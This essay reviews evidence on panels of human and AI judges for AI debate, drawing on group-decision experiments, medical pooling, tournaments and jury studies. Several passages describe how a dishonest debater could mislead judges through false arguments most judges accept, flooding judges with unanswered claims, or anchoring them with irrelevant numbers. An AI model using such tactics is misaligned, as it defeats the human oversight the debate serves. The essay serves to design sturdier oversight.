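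The ratio of AI judges to people on a panel also matters. Suppose two AI judges are each right 80% of the time and always agree. If one person joins them, the AI judges outvote that person whenever they disagree, so the panel is still right 80% of the time. A panel of one AI judge and two people who are each right 70% of the time would be right 82.6% of the time if all three err independently, even though its members are less accurate on average. Carro and colleagues didn't test this in their hybrid discussions, because they set the two AI members against each other.

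Human judges could be especially useful where an AI judge tends to make the same mistakes as a debater. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, particularly ones from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. A person is less likely to share the debater's mistake, but may know too little to notice it.

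### Applying the results to human panels

The warning about forced agreement probably applies to people too, since any rule that requires unanimity puts pressure on whoever disagrees. How often people give way is less clear. About 10% of the people in the chats run by Carro and colleagues changed their answer, compared with 13% of the judges in same-model AI panels of three. But the paper doesn't report how many of those people had been in the minority, and people may give way because of status or embarrassment, which the AI experiment didn't try to reproduce.

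The assigned beliefs are also cruder than real ones. Before the debate, AI judges' specific answers matched their general belief 87% of the time, compared with 67% for people. Two people with the same general belief will therefore disagree more often than two AI judges with the same instructions, so a vote among people has more chance to correct mistakes.

The effective number of judges is the figure organisers should be most reluctant to borrow from other studies. Kohli estimated it for humans by drawing ten labels at random from the hundred available for each sentence pair, so the estimate applies to a panel recruited at random from a large crowd. Judges who trained together or studied the same subject could be much more alike. Organisers can measure this by having their own judges assess debates with known answers and calculating how often they are wrong on the same debates.

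## Laboratory studies of groups: voting, discussion and the best member

Psychologists have long run experiments in which people answer factual questions alone and then vote, discuss the questions, or follow whoever seems most confident. These experiments give direct evidence of how people behave, which the AI panels could not, but no participant tries to mislead the group as a dishonest debater does. The results on discussion seem to conflict, mostly because some groups estimated a number and others chose between two answers.

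### Estimating a number together

The best evidence for discussion comes from *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017), an experiment with 5,180 people in the audience of a TEDx event in Buenos Aires. Each person first estimated eight quantities alone, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. People then formed groups of five and had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four of the questions. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions alone again.

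The main analysis covers the 280 groups with complete answers, or 1,400 people. The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 first answers. The agreed answers had less systematic error than the average of the members' first answers. A second chance to think doesn't explain the improvement, because revising answers to questions nobody discussed reduced the error by less than 3%. A laboratory experiment with 100 students gave similar results. The students mostly said they had reached agreement by sharing arguments and reasoning together.

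But a debate panel is like one of these groups, rather than four combined. A single group's agreed answer was not detectably better than the average of its five members' private answers. The advantage appeared only when the researchers combined the answers of three or more groups. Discussion brought answers closer together within each group but moved the groups' answers further apart, so the groups' errors could cancel when averaged.

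Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, found much less benefit when people saw one another's answers but couldn't talk. In sessions of twelve, 144 students in Zurich answered each of six questions five times, such as how many murders Switzerland had in 2006. Between rounds they saw the group's average, everyone's individual answers, or nothing. Seeing other answers drew the estimates together and made the students more confident, but it didn't significantly reduce the group's error. The students had no reason to conform, since their pay depended only on accuracy. Someone consulting such a group could easily take the narrow range of answers as a sign that its members knew the answer.

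The result also depends on which average is used. The students' first estimates of the number of murders had an ordinary average of 838, because a few people guessed far too high. The geometric mean, which gives less weight to huge guesses, was 174, much closer to the true number of 198. Lorenz and colleagues used the geometric mean. *The Crowd Classification Problem* (Becker, Guilbeault and Smith, 2021) reanalysed the data and found that the group's mean moved closer to the truth in 72% of cases. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and likewise found that the effect of social influence depends on how the first estimates are distributed.

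### Choosing between two answers

People estimating a number can move part of the way towards the group's average, but a judge choosing between two answers can only keep their answer or switch. To test how this affects groups, Becker and colleagues ran 60 trials in which 20 people answered a question such as whether more or less than 60% of Americans think science and technology improve our lives. Everyone then saw how the others had voted and answered again.

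The share of correct votes rose by an average of 9.3 percentage points in the 33 trials that began with a correct majority and fell by an average of 6.3 points in the 26 that began with a wrong majority. One trial began evenly split. In one group, a wrong majority grew from 53% to 74%. People who started out wrong changed their answer more often than people who started out right (21% versus 13%), but not often enough to raise average accuracy in the groups that began with a wrong majority.

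If the panel decides by majority vote, members who switch to the majority side don't change the verdict, even when it is wrong, but the organisers lose the information in the margin. A 4–3 vote is a sign that the debate may have been misleading. If the members see one another's votes and two of the minority switch, the organisers see a 6–1 vote instead and have less reason to suspect a problem.

Asking people for numbers before they vote doesn't solve the problem. In an earlier experiment that Becker and colleagues reanalysed, a group estimated the calories in a meal that had 729. At first, 74% of the estimates were below 600, and the average was 435. After people saw one another's estimates, the average improved to 466, but 84% were now below 600. A vote on whether the meal had fewer than 600 calories would therefore have become less accurate.

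Becker and colleagues show that if a group converges on one number, the majority grows unless the dividing line falls between the median first estimate and that number. In three earlier experiments, this rule correctly predicted between 76% and 84% of outcomes.

The same rule applies to judges who state probabilities. Suppose five judges give the true answer probabilities of 45%, 45%, 45%, 80% and 85%. Three of them would vote against it, but the average is 60%, so if discussion brings everyone to the average, all five will vote for the truth. If the probabilities are 40%, 40%, 40%, 55% and 60%, the average is 47%, and all five will vote for the wrong answer. A correct minority can win over the majority through averaging only if the minority is much surer of its answer.

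### Following the more confident person

Two people can judge more accurately together than either does alone by sharing how confident they are. In *Optimally Interacting Minds* (2010), Bahrami, Olsen, Latham and colleagues showed pairs of people two brief images, each containing six striped patches. One patch in one of the images had slightly stronger contrast than the others, and each person said which image contained it. If the partners disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint decision. When the partners were similarly good at the task, the pair did better than its better member, even without learning whether its answers were right. When one partner was much better than the other, the pair did worse than that partner.

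Bahrami and colleagues explain both results by assuming that partners accurately tell each other how sure they are. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the partners' sensitivities, meaning how strongly each perceives the signal relative to the noise in their own perception. If the pair adds up the two confidences and follows the total, its sensitivity is

(*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2.

The pair's sensitivity is greater than the better partner's only if the weaker partner is at least 41% as sensitive. For example, if the better partner identifies a signal 84% of the time, working with someone who identifies it 79% of the time raises accuracy to 90%, but working with someone who identifies it 62% of the time lowers it to 82%. The pair gives the weaker partner's confidence too much weight because that confidence reflects what they saw but not how poor their eyesight is. A pair that also knew how reliable each partner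 was could weight their confidence accordingly and reach about 85% in the second case. Debate organisers therefore need judges' track records as well as their confidence.

The partners may not need to talk. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, gave a similar visual task to 38 people working alone and afterwards matched them into pairs by accuracy. He adjusted their confidence ratings for how confident each person generally was, then used the more confident partner's answer each time. These answers were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better partners. Using the most confident person's answer in groups of three raised accuracy to 71.9%.

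Koriat then used pairs of lines and shapes, including many that most people misjudge. On the pairs most people judged correctly, the surer partner's answer was right 86% of the time, compared with 82% for the better partner's. On the pairs most people misjudged, the surer partner's answer was right only 20% of the time, compared with 27% for the better partner's and 32% for the less confident partner's. The same happens with general knowledge. When two people disagree about whether Australia's capital is Canberra or Sydney, the surer one is more likely to be wrong.

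According to Koriat, this happens because people draw on a shared set of clues about a question and feel confident when the clues that come to mind point to the same answer. Confidence therefore indicates how popular an answer is, so it is a good guide to the truth only when most people are right.

Discussion could in principle correct this, since a partner who knows better can explain why. *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Koriat, 2015) tested this with 40 pairs of students who compared lines and another 40 pairs who answered true-or-false questions about geography. One statement was that Lima is west of Miami, which most people wrongly believe. The joint accuracies below are calculated from the test statistics in the paper.

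| Questions | Alone | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Lines, most people right | 82% | 86% |
| Lines, most people wrong | 33% | 28% |
| Geography, most people right | 80% | 89% |
| Geography, most people wrong | 34% | 21% |

Discussion amplified whatever most people already believed, more than following the surer partner did. It also made people more confident on both kinds of question. When two partners agreed on a wrong answer about a misleading pair of lines, their confidence in it averaged 80%, up from 72% before they talked. Overall accuracy barely changed in either experiment, but Koriat deliberately included many misleading questions, so this is weak evidence about discussion in general.

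A less confident member can persuade a group by demonstrating that an answer is right. Koriat describes research by Trouche, Sander and Mercier on reasoning problems, in which groups tended to adopt the correct answer if any member had it, even when that member was less confident than those who were wrong. The member has to understand the solution and be able to explain it, and the others have to know enough to recognise that it is right, so this doesn't work for students who disagree about a map they half remember.

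Julia Minson and Jennifer Mueller found that people who made judgements in pairs were more confident and took less notice of outside input, which cancelled the advantage of having a partner (described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One*). A panel that reaches agreement through discussion may therefore be harder to correct than a single judge.

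Some people may do worse just because they have a partner. In the visual-search experiments of *Group Augmentation in Realistic Visual-Search Decisions via a Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface*, members of pairs got 34% of their first answers wrong, before any communication, compared with 19% and 23% for people working alone in two earlier experiments. The cause is uncertain because the researchers hadn't expected this result and were comparing separate experiments, but it is consistent with the concern that judges may take less care when they know they are on a panel.

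### Doctors of similar and unequal skill

Medical diagnosis is more like judging a debate than spotting striped patches is, because doctors interpret complicated evidence and some are much better at it than others. *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2016) used more than 20,000 diagnoses that over 140 doctors had made alone when checking for breast or skin cancer. The researchers simulated groups of these doctors and compared each group's verdict with that of its best member.

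The group tended to do better than its best member when the members were about equally accurate, but did worse when their accuracy varied widely. The pattern held whether the researchers used a majority vote or followed the most confident doctor. This agrees with what probability theory predicts for judges of unequal skill. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses* concludes that hospitals should consider doctors' accuracy when deciding, for example, which two radiologists will read the same mammogram.

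But the best member is a demanding comparison, because a hospital can't rely on its best doctor without knowing who that is. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, found that pooled decisions about mammograms caught more cancers and caused fewer false alarms than the decisions of single radiologists. Besides a majority vote, they tried a quorum rule, which recalls a patient for further tests once a set number of radiologists recommend it. A debate panel could use a similar rule if accepting a false answer were much worse than rejecting a true one.

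Pooling can also make up for a lack of expertise. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, found that groups of non-specialists diagnosed online cases more accurately than individual specialists in the relevant field. Groups as small as two did better than single doctors, and accuracy rose with group size up to nine. But these doctors listed possible diagnoses, so each could contribute one that the others had missed, which lay judges can't do when they choose between the same two answers.

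Doctors' confidence is not always a useful guide to their accuracy either. Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, analysed two sets of diagnoses by general practitioners and found confidence useful in only one.

### How many judges, and which ones

If some questions mislead most judges, a small panel can be more accurate than a large one. *Smaller crowds outperform larger crowds and individuals in realistic task conditions* (Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos, 2018) uses records of real decisions to check how often the conditions for this occur. *Social learning strategies* (Galesic, 2017) gives the average accuracy of individuals in four fields.

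| Field | Easy questions | Difficult questions |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | 88% | 34% |
| Medicine | 81% | 41% |
| Economics | 86% | 43% |
| General knowledge | 86% | 38% |

Galesic concludes that where surprising mistakes are possible, a team of five to nine can do at least as well as a larger one, provided its members are a random sample of the available experts.

The exact panel size matters less than the share of difficult questions. Suppose four election questions in five are easy and judges err independently on each question. A single judge is then right 77% of the time, a panel of three 82%, panels of five and seven 83%, and an unlimited panel 80%. If three questions in five are easy, a panel of three is the most accurate, but it is right only 68% of the time. Organisers with three judges therefore lose little by not having seven.

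Choosing a group's members by past performance can help more than adding members. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2014), in *The wisdom of select crowds*, recommend averaging the answers of about five knowledgeable people. This was accurate under a wide range of conditions in simulations and 90 existing data sets. It is a compromise between trusting one apparent expert, who may only have been lucky, and averaging everyone, which gives the least knowledgeable as much influence as the best. In a forecasting competition reported in *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016), small groups of elite forecasters likewise did better than larger groups of less skilled ones.

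The benefit depends on how well the organisers can measure skill. Huang, Broomell and Golman point out in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd* that the weights in any such scheme come from estimates that are never perfectly precise. Suppose twenty debate judges have true accuracies that average 80%, with a standard deviation of five points, and each has judged 50 debates with known answers. The five with the best records will have scored about 89%, but some of that is luck, and their true accuracy will average about 84%. If they err independently, their majority vote will be right 97% of the time, compared with 94% for five judges picked at random and 86% for the single judge with the best record.

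In this example, having five independent judges matters far more than having the best five. If all five tend to fall for the same arguments, choosing people with good records won't make up for that.

### Judges who have read the same debate

Most people in these experiments relied on what they remembered or saw for themselves. The groups in Buenos Aires could combine different facts, since one member might know the height of a different tower and someone else might have visited the Eiffel Tower. Debate judges have mostly read the same few hundred words, so discussion probably adds less.

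Carro and colleagues cite the one-minute discussions in Buenos Aires to justify keeping their own judges' chats short. But those discussions were about numbers, and their advantage came from combining several groups. The closest equivalent for debate would be to hold separate debates on a question, have a small panel discuss each, and combine the panels' verdicts. Four panels of five would require twenty judges per question, which is practical for an important audit but hardly for routine training.

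Judges who read the same text can notice different things. Judges in the New York experiment sometimes got a debate wrong because they had missed a clear argument or piece of evidence. If only one of three judges spots a quotation that settles the question, the other two could outvote that judge, but in a discussion the judge could show them the quotation. This resembles the reasoning problems in which groups adopted an answer that one member could demonstrate. Discussion should work best when the decisive evidence is short and easy to check, and worst when the verdict depends on a general impression of who argued better.

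Becker and colleagues suggest that groups that have to talk before voting should exchange facts but not opinions. On a debate panel, each judge could record a private verdict and then show the others the passages they found most important, without saying which side they favoured. After reading one another's passages, the judges would vote again in private. The organisers could then see whether the exchange had changed anyone's mind, and the judges would have no visible majority to follow. Nobody has tested this procedure with AI debates.

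The advice to follow the most confident person is the riskiest to apply to debate. In Koriat's account, confidence comes from clues that people share, and in a debate the debaters supply many of those clues. A dishonest debater who finds a false argument that most judges accept will also make those judges confident, while a judge who sees through it may hesitate because so much of the text seems to support it. Koriat had to search for questions that mislead most people, whereas debaters trained on judges' verdicts would be rewarded for finding arguments that mislead most judges.

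## Panels at work in courts and debate tournaments

In courtrooms and competitive debates, unlike in those laboratory groups, advocates argue for opposing sides whatever they privately believe, and people have long had to decide between them. Records of these decisions can show how often judges agree, how much discussion changes their minds, and whether they favour one side. They seldom show whether the judges were right, because the truth about most defendants never becomes certain, and debate judges decide which team argued better rather than which side is true.

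### One judge early, three or more later

Many tournaments use one judge in each preliminary debate and a panel in each knockout debate, mainly because judges are in short supply. A tournament with 64 teams, two to a debate, holds 32 preliminary debates at once, so panels of three would take 96 judges, while a final needs only one panel. A wrong verdict also does less harm in a preliminary debate, because a team can lose and still advance, whereas a knockout loss eliminates it. Under the tournament rules of Tufts (2017), an American university, each team debated five times before the top sixteen advanced, so a team could recover from one bad verdict in those rounds.

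Tufts required an odd number of judges in knockout debates, which rules out ties, and had them vote without conferring. Other tournaments have the panel discuss the debate first. In one experiment with academic debates, conferring before the vote didn't significantly change who won, but it changed the judges' reasons and confidence. Judges who conferred also wrote more detailed comments. Organizers who want to teach debaters may value those comments even if the verdicts are no better.

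Published counts of split votes are rare. *Inter-Judge Agreement*, a paper on two American speech tournaments held in 1990, already noted how little research there was.

### Expert and lay panels at the same debates

Monash Debaters' *comparing experienced judges and lay judges* describes an elite tournament held in 2014. Judges ranked the four teams in each debate from first to fourth. The organisers placed panels of three lay judges alongside the expert panels. They drew these lay judges from 40 college staff and students who had no debating experience and received about half an hour of instruction. Every judge wrote down a private ranking, then each panel discussed the debate and agreed or voted on a final ranking.

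A ranking of four teams orders six pairs of teams. Before discussion, two experts on the same panel ordered about 67% of these pairs the same way and two lay judges about 64%, going by the published averages. Random rankings would agree on 50%. The difference between experts and lay judges was not statistically significant, and no expert panel began in full agreement. The teams were all strong, which probably made the debates harder to judge. NCFCA, an American league, warns in its guidance *Choosing a Winner* (2025) that even experienced judges may disagree about close debates.

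In 44% of cases, the lay panel's ranking after discussion differed from the expert panel's on at most one comparison, and it never differed on more than four. But these small differences added up over five rounds, and two of the four finalists would have been different if the lay judges had decided.

Five debates had two separate lay panels, which agreed on 26 of 30 comparisons (87%), compared with 64% for individual lay judges. Five debates is a very small sample, though, and panels can also be consistent because their members share a preference. Both kinds of judge tended to favour the second team on the opposing side, which speaks last, and to mark down the team that opens the debate, but lay judges did so more strongly. The last team may argue better because it has heard everyone else, so this tendency isn't necessarily an error.

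Experts changed their minds more than lay judges, even though the lay judges had disagreed slightly more at the start. On average, the expert panels' final rankings differed from the experts' own first rankings by 1.8 comparisons, compared with 1.3 for lay judges. Monash Debaters suggest that the experts may have discovered points they had missed, or may have talked themselves out of accurate first impressions, but nobody can tell which without an answer key.

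Reputation and sex may matter too. Most of the experts probably knew who the debaters were, while the lay judges didn't. In a thesis on American college policy debate, Trice found that men were 7% more likely than women to win an extra debate, and attributed at least part of the difference to sex rather than talent. Four fifths of the judges in the debates Trice analysed were men. Organisers of AI debates can easily hide which model is speaking, but they can't hide every feature of a speech that judges might prefer for bad reasons.

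### What debaters learn from the judge

Debaters often know how their judge decides. In *Judge Philosophies*, a collection of judges' statements for an American tournament, one judge writes that he decides from his notes and may credit an unanswered argument even if he totally disagrees with it. The *General Debate Judge Guide* likewise tells judges to treat an argument as valid if the other team ignored it or answered it badly.

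Some debate judges accept any argument that the other side leaves unanswered. This keeps them from voting for their own opinions, but debaters can exploit it by making more arguments than their opponents have time to answer. The same tactic could lose before a judge who prefers one well-developed argument. With a panel of three, a debater needs only two votes and can ignore the third judge's preferences.

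The alternative, having the judge choose whichever answer seems more likely to be true, can be a poor training signal. Suppose the debaters disagree about the sum of a long list of numbers, and the judge can add only two numbers at a time. A helpful debater would split the list in half, state the sum of each half, and let the opponent dispute one of the sums. If they keep splitting the disputed part, they eventually reach two numbers that the judge can add.

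Early in training, however, debaters miss many false claims, so the judge learns little when nobody challenges a claim. Splitting the list therefore earns no reward. Late in training, if one debater answers first and usually picks the truth, the judge has good reason to believe that debater. Catching the debater in a small mistake may not change the verdict, so the opponent has little incentive to look for one.

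Treating every unanswered claim as true has a different flaw, because it rewards whoever speaks last. A compromise is to trust an unchallenged claim only if enough of the debate remained for the opponent to challenge it and for the debaters to settle the dispute. How much to trust such a claim is an open question. A panel doesn't avoid the problem, since three judges who follow the same rule give debaters much the same incentives as one.

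### How often judge and jury agree

In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American trial judges how they would have decided cases before juries. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) partly repeated the study with trials from Los Angeles, the Phoenix area, the Bronx and Washington, DC. Both studies counted half of the juries that reached no verdict as convictions and half as acquittals.

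| | 1950s (3,576 trials) | 2000–2001 (318 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Only the judge would convict | 19% | 19% |
| Only the jury convicts | 3% | 6% |
| Total agreement | 78% | 75% |

Judges and juries agreed about equally often in both periods, and when they disagreed, it was usually the judge who would have convicted. Eisenberg and colleagues found little sign that complicated evidence or law caused the disagreements. Juries seem to have required stronger proof than judges did. Among cases where the judge rated the evidence as moderately strong, only the judge would have convicted in 35, and only the jury convicted in 10.

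A judge and a jury can therefore agree about the evidence and still return different verdicts. Debate organisers can avoid this confusion by asking judges for probabilities and setting the threshold for accepting an answer themselves.

Agreement also varied by place, from 64% in Washington to 89% in the Phoenix area, though different kinds of cases may have reached trial in the two places. It varied even more with how clear the evidence was. *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (Spencer, 2006) cites an analysis of part of the 1950s data in which judge and jury agreed in 91% of the cases the judge considered clear and 59% of those the judge considered close.

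### From agreement to accuracy

Spencer shows how to estimate accuracy from agreement when nobody knows the truth. Suppose judge and jury are each right with probability *p* and err independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

*a* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

If they are right more often than not, solving for *p* gives

*p* = [1 + √(2*a* − 1)]/2.

Without the hung juries, agreement was 77% in the newer data and 80% in the older data, which gives accuracies of 87% and 89%. The 77% is also less impressive than it looks, because judges and juries both convicted most defendants and would have agreed 62% of the time by chance.

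The estimates are probably too high, since judge and jury hear the same witnesses and can make the same mistakes. For example, if each is right 80% of the time and both are wrong in 12% of cases, they agree in 84% of cases and the formula gives an accuracy of 91%. Using more detailed models, Spencer estimates that juries are right in 83% to 85% of cases and judges in 87% to 88%, and that 8% to 10% of convicted defendants were not guilty. These figures apply only to the trials in the newer study, and the models still assume that some kinds of shared error don't occur.

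Organisers of AI debates could use the same method by giving each debate to two separate panels. The agreement rate would give them a rough upper limit on the panels' accuracy without an answer key, if the panels were about equally good and right more often than not. If the two panels agreed 70% of the time, their accuracy would probably be no higher than 82%.

### Six jurors or twelve

American courts have used juries of different sizes, but their records rarely allow a fair comparison. *Six-Member and Twelve-Member Juries* describes a study of more than 650 civil cases in New Jersey, in which the two sizes of jury found for the plaintiff at rates less than two percentage points apart. But the lawyers had chosen the jury size, so the larger juries may have heard different kinds of cases. Even in a fair comparison, the two sizes could find for plaintiffs equally often and still differ in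 accuracy.

Jury size has a clearer effect on who sits on the jury. The National Center for State Courts, an American research organisation, cites a study of 133 California trials in which juries of eight were more than twice as likely as juries of twelve to have at most one black member. It also cites a 1997 meta-analysis by Saks and Marti of about 2,000 juries, which found that larger juries deliberated longer, more often failed to reach a verdict, and possibly remembered testimony more accurately.

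Probability explains much of the difference in composition. If one person in ten has a useful piece of knowledge, a random group of twelve has a 72% chance of including at least one person who has it, a group of six has a 47% chance, and a group of three has a 27% chance. A three-person debate panel will therefore often lack a perspective that is fairly common among the people the organisers recruit from.

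### Errors that professional judges share

Experience as a judge doesn't seem to stop people from giving tempting wrong answers. In *Blinking on the Bench*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007) gave 252 Florida trial judges a three-question test of whether people check their first thoughts. In one question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but 69% of the judges answered ten cents.

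The judges averaged 1.23 correct answers out of three, about the same as students at selective universities, and experience made no detectable difference. Judges who gave the tempting wrong answer to the question about the ball thought it was easier than did those who answered correctly. They expected 91% of their colleagues to get it right, compared with 65% among judges who answered correctly.

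Guthrie and colleagues also tested judges on legal problems. In one, a barrel falls on a passer-by at a warehouse. Workers secure one barrel in 1,000 carelessly, and carelessly secured barrels fall 90% of the time, compared with 1% for the others. Out of 10,000 barrels, about 9 carelessly secured ones and 100 properly secured ones will fall, so the chance that carelessness caused the accident is 8.3%. About 40% of the judges chose the correct range, 0% to 25%, and another 40% chose 76% to 100%.

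In another experiment, judges decided how much to award a man who had lost an arm in a road accident. Judges who heard only that he wanted a significant payment awarded $808,000 on average, while those who heard that his lawyer had demanded $10 million awarded $2.2 million. A debater could influence a panel in the same way by mentioning an irrelevant number early.

Guthrie and colleagues propose giving judges more time, feedback and checklists, and having them write down their reasons. Liu and colleagues suggest similar aids for AI debates. Among their judges who explained a verdict, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This doesn't prove that a checklist would help, since the more careful judges may have looked for physical evidence without one, but the idea would be easy to test.

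### When everyone has to agree

When accepting a false answer would be especially harmful, organisers might accept an answer only if every judge on the panel does. Many criminal courts require unanimity for a similar reason. But Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1998 that this rule can lead juries to convict more innocent people when jurors vote strategically. Dewan discusses this result in *When Consensus Acquits*.

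In a hypothetical jury of twelve, each juror's private impression is right 80% of the time. Half of all defendants are guilty, and every juror wants to convict only if guilt is at least 90% likely. If seven votes are enough to convict, jurors have no reason to vote against their own impressions, and the jury convicts 0.4% of innocent defendants and 98% of guilty ones.

When conviction requires all twelve votes, a juror who thinks the defendant is innocent can change the outcome only if the other eleven vote guilty. If those eleven are voting honestly, their combined impressions far outweigh the juror's own, so the juror should vote guilty too. But if every juror always voted guilty for this reason, the votes would contain no information about what the jurors thought of the case.

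The jurors' strategies balance when those who think the defendant is innocent vote guilty about 58% of the time. The jury then convicts 0.7% of innocent defendants and only 35% of guilty ones, which is worse on both measures. Real jurors discuss the case before voting, and many may never reason like this. But the example shows that a stricter rule doesn't necessarily make a wrong conviction less likely.

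### When agreement is suspicious

The Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, tried capital cases before 23 or 71 judges and freed the accused if all of them voted to convict. The medieval scholar Maimonides explained that such a court needed someone to argue for the defendant. Another explanation, from Dewan, is that a unanimous vote may mean someone has bribed or intimidated the judges.

In Dewan's model, judges usually vote independently, but sometimes an outsider controls them and they all vote to convict, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Suppose there are 23 judges, each right 60% of the time when voting independently, and an outsider controls the court in 1% of cases. A 22–1 vote to convict multiplies the odds of guilt by about 5,000, because a controlled court has no dissenters. A 23–0 vote multiplies them by only 1.0008, because independent judges this accurate almost never all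 agree, so the court was almost certainly controlled. The court also had its most junior judges vote first so that they couldn't defer to their seniors.

In an AI debate, an extremely persuasive false argument could have the same effect as the outsider. If such an argument controls more than 19% of debates, a 3–0 verdict from judges who are each right 60% of the time is weaker evidence than a 2–1 verdict. With seven such judges, the threshold at which a 7–0 verdict becomes weaker than a 6–1 verdict is about 0.24%. Unanimous verdicts were much more trustworthy in the earlier example of misleading questions because each judge still had a 40% chance of being right, so all seven were rarely wrong together.

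Organisers should audit some unanimous verdicts as well as close ones, especially if one style of argument keeps winning every vote. But they shouldn't reverse a verdict just because it is unanimous, as the Sanhedrin did, since easy debates also produce unanimous verdicts.

### What a paid judge gains by being right

A juror decides what happens to a real person, and a tournament judge often has to explain the verdict to the debaters. An anonymous online judge has neither reason to be careful. Liu and colleagues offered judges $4.50 in basic pay plus a 50-cent bonus. If careful reading raised a judge's accuracy by ten percentage points, the judge would earn five cents more on average, while skimming would save time.

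A panel judge's incentive to read carefully also depends on whose verdict determines the bonus. If the bonus depends on the majority verdict and the other two judges are each right 60% of the time, those two disagree in only 48% of debates. The judge's vote doesn't affect the outcome of the other debates, so the reward for careful reading falls by about half. Paying each judge for their own private verdict keeps the full reward and removes the reason for strategic voting.

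Organisers can't pay judges for accuracy on questions without an answer key. If they pay for agreement with the majority instead, judges will try to guess the popular answer, and a judge who notices what the others missed will lose money by saying so. A better approach is to mix in debates with known answers, pay bonuses only on those, and make them hard to tell apart from the rest.
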